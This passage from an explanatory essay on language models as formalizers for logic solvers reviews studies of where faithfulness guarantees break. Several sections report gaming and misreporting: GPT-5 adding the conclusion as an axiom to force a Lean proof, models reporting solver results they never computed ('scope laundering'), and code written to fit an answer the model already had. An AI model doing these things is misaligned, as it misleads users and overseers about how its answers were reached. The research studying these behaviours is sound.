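| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | He and Wang |

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of searching but little implicit reasoning. A ZebraLogic puzzle fits this description, with a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, favourite drink and so on, and a list of clues about who lives where. Four houses and four features give 331,776 possible arrangements. Each clue translates easily into a constraint, and the solver can search through the arrangements, backtracking when a clue rules one out. Even so, the model needed a worked example of such a program. Without one, its best score with a solver was 38.1%.

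EntailmentBank, by contrast, requires only a short search, but its school science facts are in everyday English, and the links between them often go unstated. A program in Prolog, another logic language, fails if the translation leaves out one of these links or words the same idea in two ways. Selection-Inference avoids this difficulty because its inferences stay in English, where a model can connect two facts that don't match word for word.

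The two GSM datasets differ only in the size of the numbers. GPT-4o can do the small sums in GSM8K without help, so translating them mostly adds opportunities for error, but the model still benefits from an interpreter when the numbers have seven digits.

Weak prompts for the plain-text runs may explain part of the large gain on ProofWriter. When Pan and colleagues gave the older GPT-4 worked examples, it scored 68.1% on a similar ProofWriter test, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o here.

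A weak model can benefit from a solver only if it can write the solver's language. CodeLlama-13B, a small model for code, improved its GSM8K score from 22.1% to 38.9% when it wrote Python. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small general model, scored 59.8% on ProofWriter in plain text and 0% with a solver. After Xu and colleagues trained it on translations by GPT-4o, it scored 51.9% with the solver, still below its plain-text score.

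Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, can do much of the searching themselves, in text. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) on 100 problems from each of four datasets. The models either solved the problems directly or wrote a program to solve them, in ordinary Python or for a constraint solver called Z3. They could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

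Writing a program gave worse results in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. For two models without built-in reasoning, it was worse in 4 of 8. The results varied by task:

- **Trip Planning**, which involves ordering visits to several cities: programs consistently did worse.
- **Meeting Planning**, which involves fitting in visits to friends around the city: programs tended to do better.
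- **Calendar Scheduling and ZebraLogic**: programs did reasonably well but rarely beat plain text.

The ZebraLogic result contrasts with the 43-point gain for GPT-4o. A reasoning model can already solve many of these puzzles by itself, so it benefits less from the solver's ability to search.

A solver's advantage over chain of thought should grow as problems require longer deductions, because a solver handles these easily. Pan and colleagues found this on ProofWriter, whose artificial sentences are easy to translate however long the proof is. Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems with no reasoning steps to 39.4% on problems with up to five. In a planning problem, however, every extra constraint is another chance to make a translation mistake. In 10 of 12 combinations that Amonkar and colleagues examined, Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth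 of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. If a model translated each constraint correctly 97% of the time, it would get all of them right in only 54% of problems with 20 constraints.

Two papers from 2026 also suggest that translation is the bottleneck. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites evidence that translation quality varies considerably between Z3 and two other solvers, and that accuracy varies with it. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) cites a finding that translating problems for solvers like Z3 can help when the premises are explicit, but can reduce accuracy when the translation misrepresents the problem. It also describes training models on translations that Z3 has run and checked, which made the models more reliable at this kind of task.

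The reasoning models usually needed fewer reasoning tokens to write a program than to solve the problem in text, but they still did a lot of unnecessary work. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) asked three newer reasoning models only to write the program. Even so, 85% of their reasoning traces included attempts to solve the problem, and most of those traces reached a complete answer before the solver had run.

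## What the guarantee leaves out

A model that has worked out an answer before it writes the program can simply write a program that produces that answer. For the car-park question, it could write:

```
# How many cars are there now?
answer = 5
```

The interpreter would run this code and output 5. The guarantee of Faithful Chain-of-Thought would hold, because the answer is exactly what the code computes. But the model did the addition internally, where nobody can inspect it. Lyu and colleagues concede that translation is "still opaque".

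### Choosing the lion

Selection-Inference has a similar gap, because it hides the question from the inference call but not from the selection call. Suppose the context for the question about Greg mentions two other lions, one white and one green. The answer about Greg's colour then depends on which lion the selection call picks, as the rhino's colour did in the earlier example, and hiding the question from the inference call doesn't change this.

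*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes a general form of the problem in systems where a selector passes part of a text to a predictor, which receives nothing else. A "dominant selector" reaches a decision from one part of the text and passes on another part that leads the predictor to the same decision. For example, if a product review contains both praise and criticism, the selector might settle on a positive verdict and pass on only the word "nice". The predictor's verdict would depend on "nice", but a reader would not learn how the selector weighed the praise against the criticism.

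Creswell and colleagues considered the case of the two lions and replied that a reader can see which lion the system used and decide whether to trust the answer. That is true, but a chain built on the white lion does not mention the green one, so the reader has to go back to the context to notice the omission. This is easy with ten short statements and much harder with a long contract.

A reader will notice `answer = 5` because the 3 and the 2 from the question are missing. A subtler program might use both numbers in a wrong calculation that gives the answer the model already had. A reader would have to check each line against the question to find the error, and even then could not tell whether the model made a mistake or wrote the calculation to fit its answer.

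### How current models translate

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for translations that models had distorted to make a proof work. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a similar set. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion to prove or disprove. The model translated the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation. Lean checks the proof but can't check the axioms against the English, because it accepts every axiom as true.

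In the first set of tests, the model wrote the translation and the proof in a single pass. In some runs it could choose its answer. In others, the experimenters told it to prove the conclusion true or report failure, and separately to prove it false or report failure. The version that most encouraged mistranslation added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of reporting failure. Unless the premises contradict each other, an accurate translation can't support both proofs, so if the model succeeded at both, at least one translation was wrong.

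Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these tests. When the models chose freely, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. When told to prove something that didn't follow, they usually reported failure. After the researchers excluded FOLIO problems with contradictory premises or wrong labels, only GPT-5 with the hint proved both directions of any remaining problem, and it did so for four. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it found 95 of them accurate. The share it judged inaccurate was higher with the hint (34.7%) than without it (16.0%).

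The second set of tests split the work between two calls. The first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and the second received them with the original English and had to write the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 attempts, three per problem. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In another 12, the additions contradicted other axioms, which makes any conclusion provable. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after it had tried and failed to prove the theorem. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, and its errors came from mistranslating the premises at the first stage.

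One FOLIO problem led to both kinds of error. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires an unstated rule connecting medals won in a host city with medals won at the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then still answered "uncertain" and wrote that the axiom was not legitimate.

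DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", was correct, and the judge did not flag the translation. This is a mild case, because many people would read the premise the same way. A worse case came from the single-pass tests, where the problem mentioned "a design by Max" and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a formula about designs that Max adores. The judge also missed this error.

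A deterministic solver runs the program it receives, so it can't add an axiom when a proof fails, as GPT-5 did at the proof stage. But it will still derive conclusions from a mistranslated premise, as in DeepSeek-R1's case, or from an extra axiom the model put into the translation.

Splitting the work also lowered accuracy on FOLIO, from 85.3% to 69.9% for GPT-5 and from 86.6% to 76.4% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures leave out attempts whose Lean code never passed the checker, which were more common when the work was split. If those attempts count as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 84% to 57%. Part of the loss is probably because the second call in this design could not send a bad translation back for correction.

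The translations also varied from run to run. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 71.9% of FOLIO problems when the work was split, compared with 93.6% when it was done in a single pass.

The evidence against gaming covers only what the judge could detect. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed. Correct answers may also come from unnoticed mistranslations, as in the Olympics problem.

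### Code that runs but misstates the problem

When a program won't run, the model has an error message to work from, but a program that runs and misstates the problem produces none. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, measured the two failures separately on 230 law school admission puzzles, with GPT-4o writing one program for each:

| Rounds of repair allowed | Programs that ran | Share of those that gave the right answer |
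|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% |

Repair got nearly every program to run, but fewer than half of the programs that ran gave the right answer. The drop after the third round may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that a model can eliminate an error message without correcting the translation.

One remedy is to have the model write 20 plans in English and a program from each plan. Every program tests all the answer options. Since each puzzle has exactly one right option, a program that accepts none of them, or several, must be wrong, and the system discards it. The system then picks the most common answer among the remaining programs. With GPT-4, discarding the faulty programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without this step, going from 10 programs to 20 gained less than one percentage point.

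A program can still misstate the puzzle and accept exactly one option. Even a program that ignored the puzzle and accepted only option C would pass the check. With GPT-4o, the method failed on 50 of the 230 puzzles. On 24 of these, no program passed, so the system gave no answer. On the other 26, wrong programs passed and determined the answer, though a few of those answers may be right, since Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels in the test set. The check also requires a list of options with exactly one right answer, which few questions outside exams have.

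Newer models translate these puzzles much better. With ten programs per puzzle, the method scored 93.8% with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 83.0% for chain of thought. With Kimi-K2.5 it scored 95.4%, compared with 95.7% for chain of thought, so the solver did not improve accuracy for that model. The method also uses far more tokens. With GPT-4o, ten programs took about 62,600 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 2,000 for a single chain of thought.

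In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) propose a check that does not need answer options. A model translates a statement into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, at least one translation is wrong. If they match, the first translation may still be wrong, because the later ones start from it. DeepSeek-R1's formula about the Olympics would probably be the same after the round trip. The method also includes a separate comparison of meaning, which might catch some of these cases.

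Sometimes there is no single correct translation to compare a model's formula with. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists this ambiguity as one of two main difficulties. The other is telling whether a formula means the same as the English, since models misuse the formal language, overstate the English meaning, or omit part of it.

### Comments that the solver ignores

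The English comments in Faithful Chain-of-Thought can disagree with the code, which could mislead readers who rely on them because they can't program.

Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when the two have to agree on dependencies, meaning which steps use the results of which others. They enforced three rules on the maths datasets, with majority voting over 40 chains:

- No subquestion may depend on itself, directly or through other subquestions.
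- The code for a subquestion must use every earlier result that its comment lists.
- The code must not use any earlier result that its comment leaves out.

Together, the rules lowered the score on GSM8K from 80.0% to 75.0% and on AQuA from 61.4% to 55.9%. On MultiArith, the easiest of the five datasets, the score fell by only 0.1 points. The losses suggest that some chains reached the right answer with code that did not match the comments. Even a chain that follows all three rules can have misleading comments, because the rules cover only dependencies. For example, a comment could describe subtracting the cars that left while the code below it adds them.

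### Right answers from wrong chains

Even when the comments and the code agree, both can still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to judge chains that had led to right answers, and took the majority view of at least three raters for each chain. The raters found 92% of the maths chains completely correct, but only 66.7% of the StrategyQA chains, a small sample of about 33. Most of the faults in the StrategyQA chains were in the English, where the model recalls its facts, and only 3% of the chains had faulty code.

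One StrategyQA question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The system correctly answered yes, but its chain included the subquestion "Which countries are in Pakistan?" and the reply that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. The chain is faithful, since the solver computed the answer from it, but it contains a false statement. Errors like this easily go unnoticed on yes-or-no questions, where a flawed chain has a good chance of reaching the right answer by luck.

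Lyu and colleagues reviewed the chains that raters had marked incorrect and found that the raters were wrong about 8.3% of them on StrategyQA, 41.7% on Date Understanding and 100% on CLUTRR. On Date Understanding, some raters mistakenly thought the code misused a Python library. Raters agreed least on StrategyQA, where the chains used Datalog but the raters knew Scala, because the recruitment site did not list Datalog. Correcting for the 8.3% would raise the share of correct StrategyQA chains only to about 70%. Since the method answered 63% of StrategyQA questions correctly, it probably reached the right answer through a correct chain on fewer than half of the questions.

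### Who reports the solver's answer

The guarantee also requires that the user receives the solver's actual output. If a language model passes it on, the model can change it. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the model wrote the final answer itself, so GPT-5 was able to answer "uncertain" after Lean had accepted its proof. That change was honest, but in the problem about Max's design, DeepSeek-R1 answered "true" after its reasoning had concluded "uncertain". The right answer was "false".

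A model can also present its answer as backed by a solver without running one. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a study of non-disclosure agreements. Each of the study's 610 examples pairs a contract passage with a statement. The passage may entail the statement, contradict it, or do neither, which the study calls neutral.

The examples' labels follow strict logic, which often differs from how a lawyer would read a contract. For instance, one example pairs a clause that lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed with the statement that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The pair is labelled neutral because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure.

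Five models translated the passages and statements into logic and wrote code for the solver Z3. A passage entails a statement if the passage can't be true while the statement is false, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. Z3 ran the code in one condition, and in the other the experimenters prompted the model to run the solver itself and report the result. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

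| Model | Accuracy when Z3 ran the code | Accuracy when the model reported the result | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 65.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 69.1% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 64.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 58.6% | 28.7% |

Every model scored higher when it reported the result itself than when Z3 computed it. Unusable code, which counted as wrong, explains part of the gap. When Llama's code was usable, Z3's accuracy was about 59%, much the same as when Llama reported the result. But Claude had no unusable code, and its gap was still 8.5 points.

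The models often had not run the solver. They reported an entailment or a contradiction when running the code gave "neutral", a failure that Wang and colleagues call *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% with invalid cases excluded). The models apparently filled gaps in the contract with assumptions missing from their own formulas. The resulting answer was sometimes right, but a reader who saw it next to the formulas would wrongly think it came from them.

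Running Z3 removes this shortcut, but the translation can still be inaccurate. In translating a contract passage that required each party to return materials on request, the model added several axioms that the passage did not support, including permissions and obligations that outlast the contract. The models were prompted to write out the assumptions behind a contract, which may have encouraged such additions. Z3 used the added axioms as premises, so its answer was faithful to the code but not to the contract.

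Scope laundering is easy to prevent, because an ordinary program can run the solver and show its output directly to the user. Anyone with the code can also run it again and compare the results. A bad translation is harder to detect, partly because people disagree about what a contract implies. The study's two annotators gave the same label to only 81% of the examples they compared.
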